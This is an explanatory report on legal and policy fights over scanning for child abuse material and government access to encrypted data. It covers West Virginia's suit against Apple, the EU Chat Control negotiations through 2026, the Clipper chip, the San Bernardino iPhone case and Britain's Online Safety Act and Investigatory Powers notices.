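McCuskey, the West Virginia Attorney General, emphasizes the number of reports that companies send to NCMEC. By his figures, Apple filed 267 in 2023, Google 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. The comparison with Meta is unfair, because Meta runs huge social networks where people share pictures with strangers. Google is a better comparison, since it also stores people's private photos, though it runs many other services as well. Even so, the gap is so large that it almost certainly reflects how little Apple looks for abuse material, though it doesn't show how much of it iCloud contains.

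Apple moved the case to a federal court on 1 April, Legal Newsline reported. It argued that by sending reports to NCMEC it was acting under a federal officer. The argument was awkward for a technology company because American prosecutions rely on companies' scans being private searches, although the two legal tests differ. The federal judge rejected it and sent the case back to the state court. Apple then gave notice that it would appeal, according to WOAY's *Federal judge rules that West Virginia’s lawsuit against Apple will remain*.

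No court has yet decided whether Apple broke West Virginia's law. If the state wins the order it wants, the first person Apple reports as a result will have good reason to argue that the state searched his photos without a warrant.

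## The European Union's regulation on detecting child sexual abuse online

American law requires companies to report abuse material but does not require them to look for it. On 11 May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed a regulation that would let authorities order a service to search its users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. Opponents call the plan "Chat Control".

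The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text. EU citizens elect the Parliament, while national governments vote in the Council, where a different country holds the chair, or Presidency, every six months. When the two disagree, they negotiate with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. They were still negotiating in December 2026, four and a half years after the proposal. By then the governments had given up on ordering services to scan everyone, and the main dispute was about messages that providers can read and have searched voluntarily for years.

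### From a risk assessment to an order

Suppose an app lets teenagers exchange photos and chat with strangers. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, a legal summary, the app's owner would have to assess the risk that people use it to spread abuse material or groom children, and then reduce that risk, for example by checking ages or offering parental controls. If a national authority thought this wasn't enough, it could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the owner to install scanning software and use it for up to 24 months to find abuse material and up to 12 months to find grooming. The owner would have to use the least intrusive technology available, and both the owner and users could appeal.

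An order could cover known material, new material or grooming. For known material, the provider could compare the hashes of files with a list from a new EU Centre, which would do some of the work that NCMEC does in the United States. Searches for new material and grooming make far more mistakes than hash matching, so negotiators have argued at length about which of the three a search may cover.

A search warrant names a person or place that the police have reason to suspect, whereas a detection order would name a service. Mondaq lists "targeted application" among the safeguards. But Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, writes that the Commission wanted services to search all users' content. His article appeared on netzpolitik.org, which campaigns against surveillance. Both descriptions could fit an order that singled out one risky app and then covered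 everyone on it. A girl who used the app only to message her cousins could have her photos checked for two years.

If the app was end-to-end encrypted, its owner would have to give up the encryption or scan on users' phones, as Apple had planned to do with photos being uploaded to iCloud.

### The case for the law

When scanning is voluntary, each company decides whether to scan, and an offender can move to a service that doesn't. A law that applied to every risky service would make this harder. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026), the Commission's representative told the governments in November 2026 that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching at scale across the EU.

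Spain's representative added that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This supports making companies search what they publish, but it is weaker evidence for searching private messages, because anyone can look for videos on a public platform without reading other people's correspondence.

Child-protection groups also argue that searching only suspects would come too late. In TechRadar's *Chat Control*, Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns for the law, calls such a limit a mistake given the scale of the problem. The police need some reason to suspect a person, and a company's report is often the first they have. Since companies send nearly all the reports that NCMEC receives, requiring prior suspicion could remove the main way the police find suspects. Supporters of targeted searches can reply that victims' reports, undercover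 work and searches of public websites would still produce suspects, but this is only a partial answer because those sources would almost certainly produce fewer.

The Foundation says that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy. In December 2025, a coalition of children's rights advocates went further and called for a permanent legal basis for companies to voluntarily detect every form of abuse, including grooming. In July, Murphy (2026) reported in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* that the Children's Rights Alliance, an Irish campaign group, had asked Ireland to use its Council Presidency to secure lasting protection while balancing it with online privacy.

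### Why the EU's own lawyers objected

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data. A law may limit these rights for a good purpose, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it must leave the essence of each right intact.

In July 2022, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal. They feared that the law could lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of nearly all electronic communications, and that companies would stop offering end-to-end encryption. They wanted the Commission to remove searches of messages for grooming from the proposal, and they doubted that software could recognise new abuse material accurately enough.

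The Council's Legal Service, which advises the EU's member governments, reached a similar conclusion in April 2023. It advised that detection orders would give general access to the content of messages, including those of people with no link to any crime, and so risked violating the essence of the right to privacy. The EU's Court of Justice had already rejected laws that made telephone companies keep records of everybody's calls to fight ordinary crime. Reading messages is more intrusive than keeping those records, so it is hard to defend after that ruling. The Legal Service thought a lawful order would have to target people with some connection to abuse.

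These opinions are advisory, and only the Court of Justice could strike the regulation down. But the opinions made that outcome look likely enough to influence the negotiations. The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled against weakening encryption for all users.

Making the search voluntary does less to answer the objection in Europe than it would in America, because European privacy rules restrict companies as well as governments. Google therefore needs a special exemption to search Gmail. In 2026 the Legal Service objected to a compromise that included voluntary scanning because, Meister reports, it still involved a general search of personal communications. The Service saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

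A European law that let inspectors routinely search home computers for simulated suffering would probably meet the same objection, because most of the owners would have no connection to any crime. Its supporters probably couldn't overcome that objection by arguing that torturing a mind is an exceptionally grave wrong, since the Legal Service didn't accept the gravity of child abuse as grounds for a general search.

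### Parliament chooses suspects and the governments choose permission

Parliament settled its position on 22 November 2023. It kept detection orders but wanted each one to be approved by a judicial authority, limited in time and used only as a last resort. Orders would target suspected users or groups of users, and end-to-end encrypted messages would be exempt.

The governments took two years longer. Mondaq describes several compromises that failed to win enough support, including limiting orders to high-risk services and scanning users' phones only with their consent. While holding the Presidency in 2025, Denmark tried to revive compulsory scanning, even for encrypted services, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. It gave up on 30 October. Denmark explained in a note, reported by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, that governments objected only to the compulsory searches. They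 were concerned about users' rights and cybersecurity, and some doubted that reliable technology existed.

Spain, supported by Bulgaria and Hungary, proposed requiring companies to search at least the "open areas" of their services, where much abuse material is publicly accessible. *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025), a leaked report of a working-group meeting, records that the Presidency called the idea ambitious but didn't take it up, to avoid further discussions. The Presidency pointed out that a review clause would still allow for detection orders later. Agence Europe (2025) reported that the Presidency would also add a sentence to the preamble stating that nothing in the law imposed a duty to detect.

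The governments adopted this position on 26 November 2025. It would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. It would also sort services into three risk categories, and those in the highest category might have to help develop technology to reduce the risk. Survivors could ask for the removal of pictures of themselves, and the EU Centre would check that companies complied.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
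|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority order a search? | Yes | Yes, as a last resort and with judicial approval | No |
| Whose content can the company search? | Everyone's on the service | That of suspected users or groups | Everyone's, if the company chooses to |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Orders can cover them | Exempt from orders | No orders |

Parliament, which worried more about privacy, now wanted compulsory searches, while the governments in the Council wanted none. But Parliament's searches would cover far fewer people. Under the Council's version, a company could voluntarily search hundreds of millions of users without involving a judge.

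Critics doubted that scanning would really be voluntary. The Danish proposal would let a company count scanning as one of its measures to reduce risk, so the owner of a messaging app that regulators considered dangerous might decide that scanning was the easiest way to satisfy them. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the privacy campaigner Ken Macon, who thinks the text rewards or penalises services according to whether they scan. "Penalises" may be too strong for a law that requires no scanning, but such pressure is plausible because regulators could still judge a company's other measures inadequate.

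The Council's compromise relies on providers to search voluntarily, so a European government couldn't use it to look for simulated suffering on home computers, where there would be no provider.

### The temporary law runs out

While the institutions argued about the permanent law, the interim regulation kept voluntary scanning legal. They adopted it in July 2021 and in April 2024 extended it until 3 April 2026. On 19 December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years, and the governments' ambassadors agreed on 28 January.

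Parliament wanted a shorter extension with new limits. According to Cybernews' *Your private chats, scanned?*, it wanted companies to scan only the messages of people whom a judge suspected of distributing abuse material, and to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. The governments supported the Commission's text without changes. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* reports that a second round of talks ended in deadlock on 16 March.

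Parliament then rejected the extension altogether. Mondaq dates the vote to 20 March and gives the result as 307 to 306, but a note from the Council of the EU (2026) dates it to 26 March. The one-vote margin also seems to come from a different vote. In a passage Tsai later added to his post, the campaigner Patrick Breyer says Parliament first rejected the automated assessment of unknown content by a single vote. The regulation lapsed on 3 April, though several large companies kept scanning.

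German politicians, including Chancellor Friedrich Merz, complained about the gap. In mid-June the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, called at an EU summit for a new attempt at a temporary deal. bluewin reports that this drew heavy criticism because Parliament had tasked her in March with telling the Commission and the Council that it rejected the proposal. The governments then formally adopted the extension as the Council's position and sent it back to Parliament for a second reading.

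### How 314 votes lost to 276

At first reading, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast, so absent members don't affect the result. At second reading, it needs a majority of all its members (360 votes in July 2026) to reject or amend the Council's text, so opponents who miss the vote help the text pass. If Parliament does neither within about three months, the text becomes law.

On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the Council's text, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, an Austrian news report. Most of those voting wanted to end the scanning law, but they were 46 votes short of the 360 they needed. More than a hundred members didn't vote. Mondaq reports 311 votes against the law, 228 in favour and 92 abstentions that day, but may be describing a different vote. Its figures also show more opponents than supporters,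 but fewer than 360.

netzpolitik.org called this a procedural trick. The rule itself is in the EU's treaties, and it applies to every law that reaches a second reading under the ordinary procedure. But the governments did choose to send back an extension that Parliament had already thrown out, knowing that it would now be harder to reject. A future government that wanted to keep an inspection power alive could look for similar advantages in its own rules.

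The opponents did get part of what they wanted, because Parliament adopted five amendments, which another Council of the EU (2026) note lists by number. Amendments at second reading need the same 360 votes, so more than half of all members were willing to protect encrypted messages, although there was no such majority for ending the scanning of readable ones.

According to Kosmo, the regulation's new wording excludes content to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be" applied (in English translation). The words "will be" matter most because they also exclude a picture that an app is about to encrypt, which is when client-side scanning would check it. The previous version had no explicit exclusion, so a company could have argued that it was allowed to scan the picture before encryption.

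The law's requirement for human review is less strict than bluewin's account suggests. Companies must have people overseeing the software, but according to Kosmo, the explicit duty to confirm a case before reporting it applies mainly to new material and possible grooming. A company may report an automatic match with a known image to the authorities without anyone there opening it.

The governments accepted the amendments so that the law could return quickly. France agreed, but in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) it regretted that the talks hadn't dealt adequately with access to data and insisted that the temporary text was separate from the permanent law. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 July, a day later than most press reports do. The law, Regulation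 (EU) 2026/1881, expires on 3 April 2028.

The old regulation's expiry date did not stop companies from scanning, but it forced the governments to come back to Parliament, which then won an exemption for encrypted messages that the governments had refused in March. A permanent law would not have given Parliament that opportunity.

### What the negotiators settled during 2026

Talks on the permanent law had begun in December 2025. In April the Cypriot Presidency asked the other governments whether the law should treat publicly accessible content differently from private messages, according to a leaked note from the Council of the EU (2026). For public content it suggested detection orders, voluntary searches and searches by the EU Centre itself. Searching public content was much less controversial, because someone who posts a picture publicly has little privacy to lose.

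By June the institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. Meister concluded that client-side scanning was probably no longer under consideration and called this a great success, if it lasted. A Council document from July records that Parliament had made the protection of encrypted messages a condition for discussing detection at all. France's representative later described this protection as a concession by the governments.

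Parliament and the governments still disagreed about readable private messages. The governments doubted that Parliament's targeted orders would be useful, since the police can already demand a suspect's data from a provider and examine it themselves. This is a reasonable objection to orders against one named person. Orders against a group of suspected users might do more, but the larger the group, the closer the order comes to the general search that Parliament opposes.

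The governments were also divided. Meister's leaked minutes show France and Hungary demanding the widest possible voluntary scanning, with France leaving itself no room to negotiate. Germany also favoured broad scanning, although it had said publicly in 2025 that it opposed searches without suspicion. Italy, Poland and Austria criticised any scanning by providers.

At the sixth political trilogue, on 29 September, negotiators agreed on the EU Centre's tasks but not on private messages. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, describes a new idea called "search plans". A company would apparently have to say which technology it planned to use and how it would prevent errors. Even the German negotiators weren't sure what the term meant, and they rejected the plans beforehand.

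The compromise text for that meeting would have let a search cover "specific parts of an online service or, where possible, individual users". The first option could make the limit almost meaningless, because a search could include millions of people if all the group chats on a popular app counted as one part. The Council also insisted that companies find no less abuse material than they do under voluntary scanning. Targeted searches could hardly meet that condition, since they leave most users' content unsearched. Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited Parliament and public pressure with preventing a "dirty deal".

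### The Irish Presidency tries to finish the law

Ireland took over the Presidency in July and wanted to conclude the talks by 8 December. The leaked German cable, dated 18 November, shows that the two sides were still far apart. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known material, new material and grooming. Several others accepted new material but not grooming, and some wanted known material only. France and Hungary would not accept dropping grooming. According to the Presidency, Parliament wanted companies to search only for known material, and only among specific users after prior approval.

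The Presidency had reached compromises with Parliament's chief negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, but the negotiators for the other political groups wouldn't support them. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Presidency considered approaching the groups' leaders instead. It denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens, said that Parliament was standing firm because any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and fail in court.

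The Presidency made a new offer in a paper dated 27 November, which soon leaked. According to heise online's *Chat scanning*, the permanent law would extend the exemption for voluntary scanning indefinitely. In return, the governments would accept detection orders for private content, which they had previously refused. The orders would apply to individual users or specific parts of a service and cover both known and new material. The EU would decide about grooming later.

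Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, called the offer ridiculous because Parliament would get its targeted searches on top of the general ones it wanted to prevent. According to the Council's record from July, however, Parliament could accept orders alongside voluntary searches, provided that they targeted specific people and came with safeguards. The Presidency was offering voluntary searches without the targeting.

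### Would the new offer bring back scanning on phones?

The German Bar Association also objected that the Presidency wanted to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. Reuter (2026) reported the warning on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The day before, anoni.net had still described encrypted content as provisionally excluded from the law.

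Both accounts could be accurate. If the general exclusion from June stays in the final law and applies to every part of it, the section on voluntary scanning doesn't need a second one. Otherwise, companies could return to their legal position before April 2026, when the temporary law didn't explicitly rule out scanning phones. The exemption would remove a legal obstacle to scanning phones without requiring any company to do it. A regulator could then encourage companies to scan as a way of reducing risk.

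The negotiators could settle the matter by copying the July wording into the permanent law. The governments have already accepted that wording, so if they refuse it now, the Bar Association's suspicion will look much more justified.

The dispute also divided the German government. Campaigners wrote to the justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, reminding her that the government had promised in 2025 to oppose searches without suspicion. They accused the interior ministry of supporting such searches in Brussels as long as companies carried them out voluntarily.

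### The scientists' letter

On 1 December researchers in computer security and privacy published *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), their fifth open letter on the proposal since July 2023. It had 594 signatures from 34 countries, and Cybernews later counted 629. The researchers asked the EU to do as Parliament proposed and limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority, never applying it to a whole service or region.

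They first object that perceptual hashes are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed, citing recent research that includes work on PhotoDNA. Offenders can alter pictures to avoid a match, and attackers could create false matches to incriminate innocent people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. This danger is consistent with the very low rate of accidental matches that the Commission cites for PhotoDNA, because attackers would create the matches deliberately.

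The scientists' argument is stronger for new material and grooming. They know of no research showing that anyone can build a reliable detector with an error rate below a few percent. When almost every message is innocent, even a 1% error rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

The signatories compare client-side scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes and sending the footage to the police. They consider it obvious that citizens would never accept the camera. The comparison is unfair to a system like Apple's, which would have shown a reviewer nothing until an account had about 30 matches. It better fits software that reads all of a teenager's messages for signs of grooming. It also comes close to describing an inspector who searches home computers for simulated suffering, since that inspector really would be watching private homes for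 violence.

They also expect function creep, such as a less democratic government using the system to find jokes about its leaders. Another worry is that many teenagers send each other sexual pictures. A classifier may correctly identify such a picture as a sexual image of a minor, although no adult has abused anyone, and a report could expose the teenagers it was supposed to protect.

Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, has dismissed objections of this kind as "misconceptions" about how detection works. He has a good case for known images, at least where nobody is attacking the system. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, reported on 2 December that the Foundation had told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless the institutions agreed on the law "without delay".

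The governments' ambassadors met that same day to discuss a mandate for the trilogue planned for 8 December. Reuter wrote afterwards that an agreement there was far from certain. If the negotiators don't reach one, the interim regulation will still let companies scan readable messages until it expires in April 2028, which gives the negotiators another 16 months to agree.

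## Government demands for access to encrypted data

EU negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, but police and intelligence agencies still want to read them. Governments have been asking for more than thirty years for exceptional access, which is a way for the authorities to read a person's encrypted data with legal permission but without that person's help. Scanning checks everybody's content, whereas exceptional access lets the police read only the data of people they choose. Companies would still have to build it into everyone's phone or account, since they can't know in advance whom the police will suspect.

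### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency. The chip would protect calls from eavesdroppers, but the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow. Nobody had to buy one, but the administration hoped its own purchases would make Clipper the standard.

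Each chip had a serial number and a secret key of 80 binary digits. Two government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury, each held one part of the key. To take a shorter example, suppose the key is 1011 and the first part is a random number, 0110. The second part has a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ, which makes it 1101. Anyone with both parts can recover the key by writing a 1 wherever the two parts differ. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key, so a thief or a corrupt official would need both.

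At the start of each call, the two phones agreed on a new key. The chip then used a "family key" that all the chips shared to encrypt a block of data, and sent it. The block contained the call's key (already encrypted with the chip's own key), the chip's serial number and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors. Police with a court order could record the call, open the block with the family key and read the serial number. They would then ask the two bodies for their parts of the chip's key, rebuild it and use it to recover the call's key. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was right.

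In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* how users could evade the key escrow. The checksum had only 16 binary digits, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A user who found such a block could use the NSA's strong encryption without giving the police a usable block. Blaze tested a related NSA device for computers, which took about 38 milliseconds per attempt, or 42 minutes on average to find a block that passed. This was too slow for most phone calls but fast enough for email and stored files.

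The NSA could have repaired the checksum, but the plan had other problems. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts couldn't test it properly. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone the American government could listen in on. Criminals could encrypt their messages with other software, some of it free, before the chip encrypted them again. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and by 1996 the plan had failed. Nvidia has since cited it as a warning against building remote controls into AI chips.

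The Clipper chip failed partly because customers could refuse it. A government that made such a chip compulsory wouldn't have to persuade customers, but it would still have to deal with foreign products and people who added their own encryption.

### The locked iPhone in San Bernardino

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with the police. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone locked with a passcode. The county that employed him owned the phone and agreed to a search. Apple handed over his iCloud backups, but the latest was made about six weeks before the attack.

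The FBI couldn't try every passcode, because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of its operating system without these protections. The phone needed about 0.08 seconds to check each guess, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. A six-digit code would have taken up to 22 hours.

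The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple objected that Congress had never authorised courts to make a company attack its own security, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech. The government replied that it wanted help with only one phone and that Apple could keep the software. Apple could have tied the software to that phone's serial number, since iPhones run only operating systems that Apple has signed. But other prosecutors also had locked phones, and the same legal argument would have applied to those phones.

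Two weeks later a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drugs case. In March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because somebody outside the FBI had offered a way into the phone. The method worked, and the government dropped its case before any higher court ruled on whether a judge could make Apple write such software.

The FBI reportedly found little of value on the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau hadn't consulted all its own specialists before going to court. The head of one unit knew of a contractor that had almost finished developing a way to unlock the phone.

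### Why a way in for the police is a target for everyone

*Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (Alsop, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main objection to exceptional access, which is that a backdoor for one party is a vulnerability for all. Encryption can check whether someone has the right key, but not whether that person is an honest police officer. If one key opens many people's data, anybody who steals it, bribes an employee for it or legally compels the company to use it can read that data too.

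If a secret opens the data of n customers, and attackers have a probability q of obtaining it in a given year, the expected number of customers exposed that year is n × q. With 100 million customers and a risk of one in a thousand, that is 100,000 a year. In most years no data would be exposed, but a successful attack would expose everybody's at once. Splitting the secret, as Clipper's designers did, lowers q. But more customers make the secret more valuable, so attackers will work harder to get it. With end-to-end encryption there is no such secret, and attackers have to break into devices or deceive their owners.

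Many messaging apps also use forward secrecy, which means they keep changing their keys and delete the old ones. A thief who steals today's key can't use it to read last month's messages. A system that let the police decrypt old messages would have to store the old keys, which would undo this protection. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made this point in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They also warned that access systems would be complicated, and that complicated systems have more flaws.

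The argument doesn't prove that every access system will end in disaster. Companies already guard similar secrets. Apple has keys to most of the data on iCloud, because most customers leave the stronger encryption off, and a thief who obtained the key it uses to sign updates could attack iPhones everywhere. Supporters of exceptional access can reasonably ask why Apple couldn't guard one more secret. One answer is that Apple's signing key stays inside one company, whereas an access system would have to respond quickly to thousands of requests from many police forces, which would give more people an opportunity to misuse it.

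Opponents often cite a breach of American telephone companies that became public in 2024. Since 1994 a federal law has required these companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials linked to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine of them. According to the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers took customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. Alsop and colleagues note that the two agencies also warned about the risks of sending unencrypted texts between iPhones and Android phones.

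The breach shows that a foreign power can reach systems built for the police, but not that the hackers got in through those systems. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment. Because phone calls aren't usually end-to-end encrypted, hackers deep inside a network could intercept some of them even without the systems built for the police.

A Greek case is clearer evidence. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on wiretapping functions that Vodafone Greece had in its exchanges but wasn't using, and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. A permanent way in for Bostrom and Shulman's inspector would be at least as attractive to spies, since it would give access to everything on a computer.

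### What the police say they are missing

Police argue that encryption protects criminals as well as everyone else. A judge can approve a warrant for a suspect's messages, but the company can't produce them, so some crimes go unpunished and others undetected.

It's hard to tell how often encryption stops an investigation. The FBI said that it had failed to open 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the correct number wouldn't show how many investigations failed as a result, because the police can often get call records, location data or unencrypted backups, or find the messages on the other person's phone. They can also hack a suspect's device.

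But some locked phones contain important evidence. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed about four months to get into his two iPhones without Apple's help, and said it found evidence on them of years of contact with al-Qaeda. If he had been planning another attack with someone else, four months could have been too long. Hacking is also expensive, and it relies on flaws that criminals and foreign spies can exploit until someone fixes them.

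The police argument is strongest for crimes that nobody reports, such as the abuse of a child who tells no one. The fall in reports from European messaging services in 2024, which NCMEC attributes partly to encryption, supports this argument. Yet exceptional access would do little about unreported crimes, because the police would still need to suspect someone before asking for a warrant.

### How client-side scanning seemed to avoid the dispute

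In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, the British officials who later defended client-side scanning, suggested a way to listen in on encrypted chats without breaking the encryption. The provider would add the police to the conversation as another participant, and the app would hide this from the others. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp joined civil-liberties groups and security experts in opposing the idea. They argued that people need to know whom they are writing to, and that an app designed to deceive them about this could also let in an impostor.

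Client-side scanning seemed to avoid the problem because the phone checks a picture before encrypting it, so nobody needs a spare key or has to join the conversation. The method can also find offenders the police don't know about. Supporters can truthfully say that the encryption still works, but Alsop and colleagues compare scanning to someone reading your letters before you seal the envelope, and conclude that it "completely undermines" the privacy that end-to-end encryption promises.

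This seems too strong for software that looks only for known images. The security risk is also different. A thief who stole Apple's list of hashes couldn't have decrypted anyone's photos with it, though somebody could have tampered with the list, as Abelson and colleagues objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. So client-side scanning removes the danger of a stolen master key, but it searches innocent people who mostly wouldn't be searched under exceptional access.

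### Britain's unused power to require scanning

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 could force this choice on messaging services. Section 121 lets Ofcom send a company a "technology notice" if it decides that this is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) explains that a notice can require a service to use a specific technology against terrorist or child abuse content, or to develop technology against child abuse content. For child abuse content, the power extends to private messages, so it raises the same problem for encrypted apps as the Commission's 2022 proposal.

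Before the law passed, WhatsApp and Signal said they would not weaken their encryption, and Signal threatened to leave Britain. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would require scanning only where it was technically feasible, but the scanning power stayed in the law.

Ofcom doesn't seem to have used this power yet. It can only require a company to use "accredited technology", meaning products that Ofcom or a body it appoints has approved against minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026) describes only preparatory work during 2025. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) Ofcom gave the government its advice in May 2026, and the government published the standards on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).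 *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom had not announced any accredited products by mid-November. Ofcom may be able to order a company to try to develop a tool before any product is accredited, since such an order wouldn't need an existing product.

Accreditation will be weaker evidence of accuracy than the name suggests. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that the regulator's recommended standards don't require developers to test products on a particular collection of images, or on one with a fixed ratio of illegal to innocent content. Britain's National Crime Agency had asked for such ratios to be explicit. The ratio matters because most flags can be false when illegal content is rare, and Ofcom expects these products to work mainly among innocent content. Ofcom says it will consider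 whether a product suits a particular service when deciding whether to send that service a notice.

Ofcom will also wait until then to consider the dangers to encryption. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection software, asked Ofcom to consider approving hash matching in general, but Ofcom decided it must approve individual products, partly because a general approval could defeat the purpose of the standards. A developer could therefore receive approval for a product before anybody had decided whether it would be safe in an encrypted app.

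A company would have some chance to object. Ofcom must first send it a warning notice and will assess in every case whether the company can technically comply, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. Ofcom will also consider the cost.

Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) cites a legal opinion by the barrister Matthew Ryder, who argues that a notice to one company would achieve little because offenders would switch to another app. The campaign group concludes that Ofcom would probably have to send notices to every provider at once, and that end-to-end encryption could disappear from Britain. Ryder is probably right that many offenders would switch, but some would stay, since many still use services they know are scanned. Ofcom must also assess each company separately, which would make it difficult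 to send all the notices at once.

For now, Ofcom has chosen a more limited approach. On 16 November 2026 it announced that large platforms would have to look for known and new abuse material, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin reports that platforms could judge an encrypted group by its profile picture, description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Campaigners had asked for scanning on phones, but Ofcom said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". It didn't rule out a technology notice requiring an app to scan messages before encrypting them.

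### The secret order to Apple

The British government has a more direct power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to be able to help with surveillance warrants. The company generally can't tell anyone that it has received one.

Apple received such a notice in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* reported it on 7 February. Later that month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. This optional end-to-end encryption covers device backups, photos, notes and other files on iCloud, and Apple had introduced it when it cancelled its photo-scanning plan. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* quotes Apple as saying that it has never built a backdoor or master key and "never will".

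Apple kept that promise by withdrawing the feature in Britain. Without it, Apple holds the keys to these files and can give the files to the police when the law requires it. The government therefore gained access to files that British customers might otherwise have encrypted, before any court had decided whether its order was lawful. Those customers also lost some protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's servers, though they are no worse off than before the feature existed, or than customers elsewhere who never turn it on. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in Britain.

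The first notice seems to have reached far beyond British customers. Apple challenged it at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Because the government would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, the tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts". Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on these facts, the notice covered all iCloud users worldwide. Apple would have needed the ability to open any customer's files, although the police and intelligence agencies would have needed warrants for particular people, places or investigations.

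The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and later reports described it as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

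On 19 November 2026 the tribunal officially confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had at first wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret, according to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). By the time of the latest hearing, newspapers had quoted British officials about the order, and Gabbard's post about it had more than three million views. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary's witness said ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny any notice, and that an investigation had found no government source for the reports. The tribunal ruled that the government "has not established that it would be damaging to national security" to acknowledge the notice, as quoted in The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access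 to Apple data*.

The notice remains in force, as far as outsiders can tell, and the tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, along with a claim by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. It must also decide how much of the notice to make public. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection will stay unavailable in Britain in the meantime.

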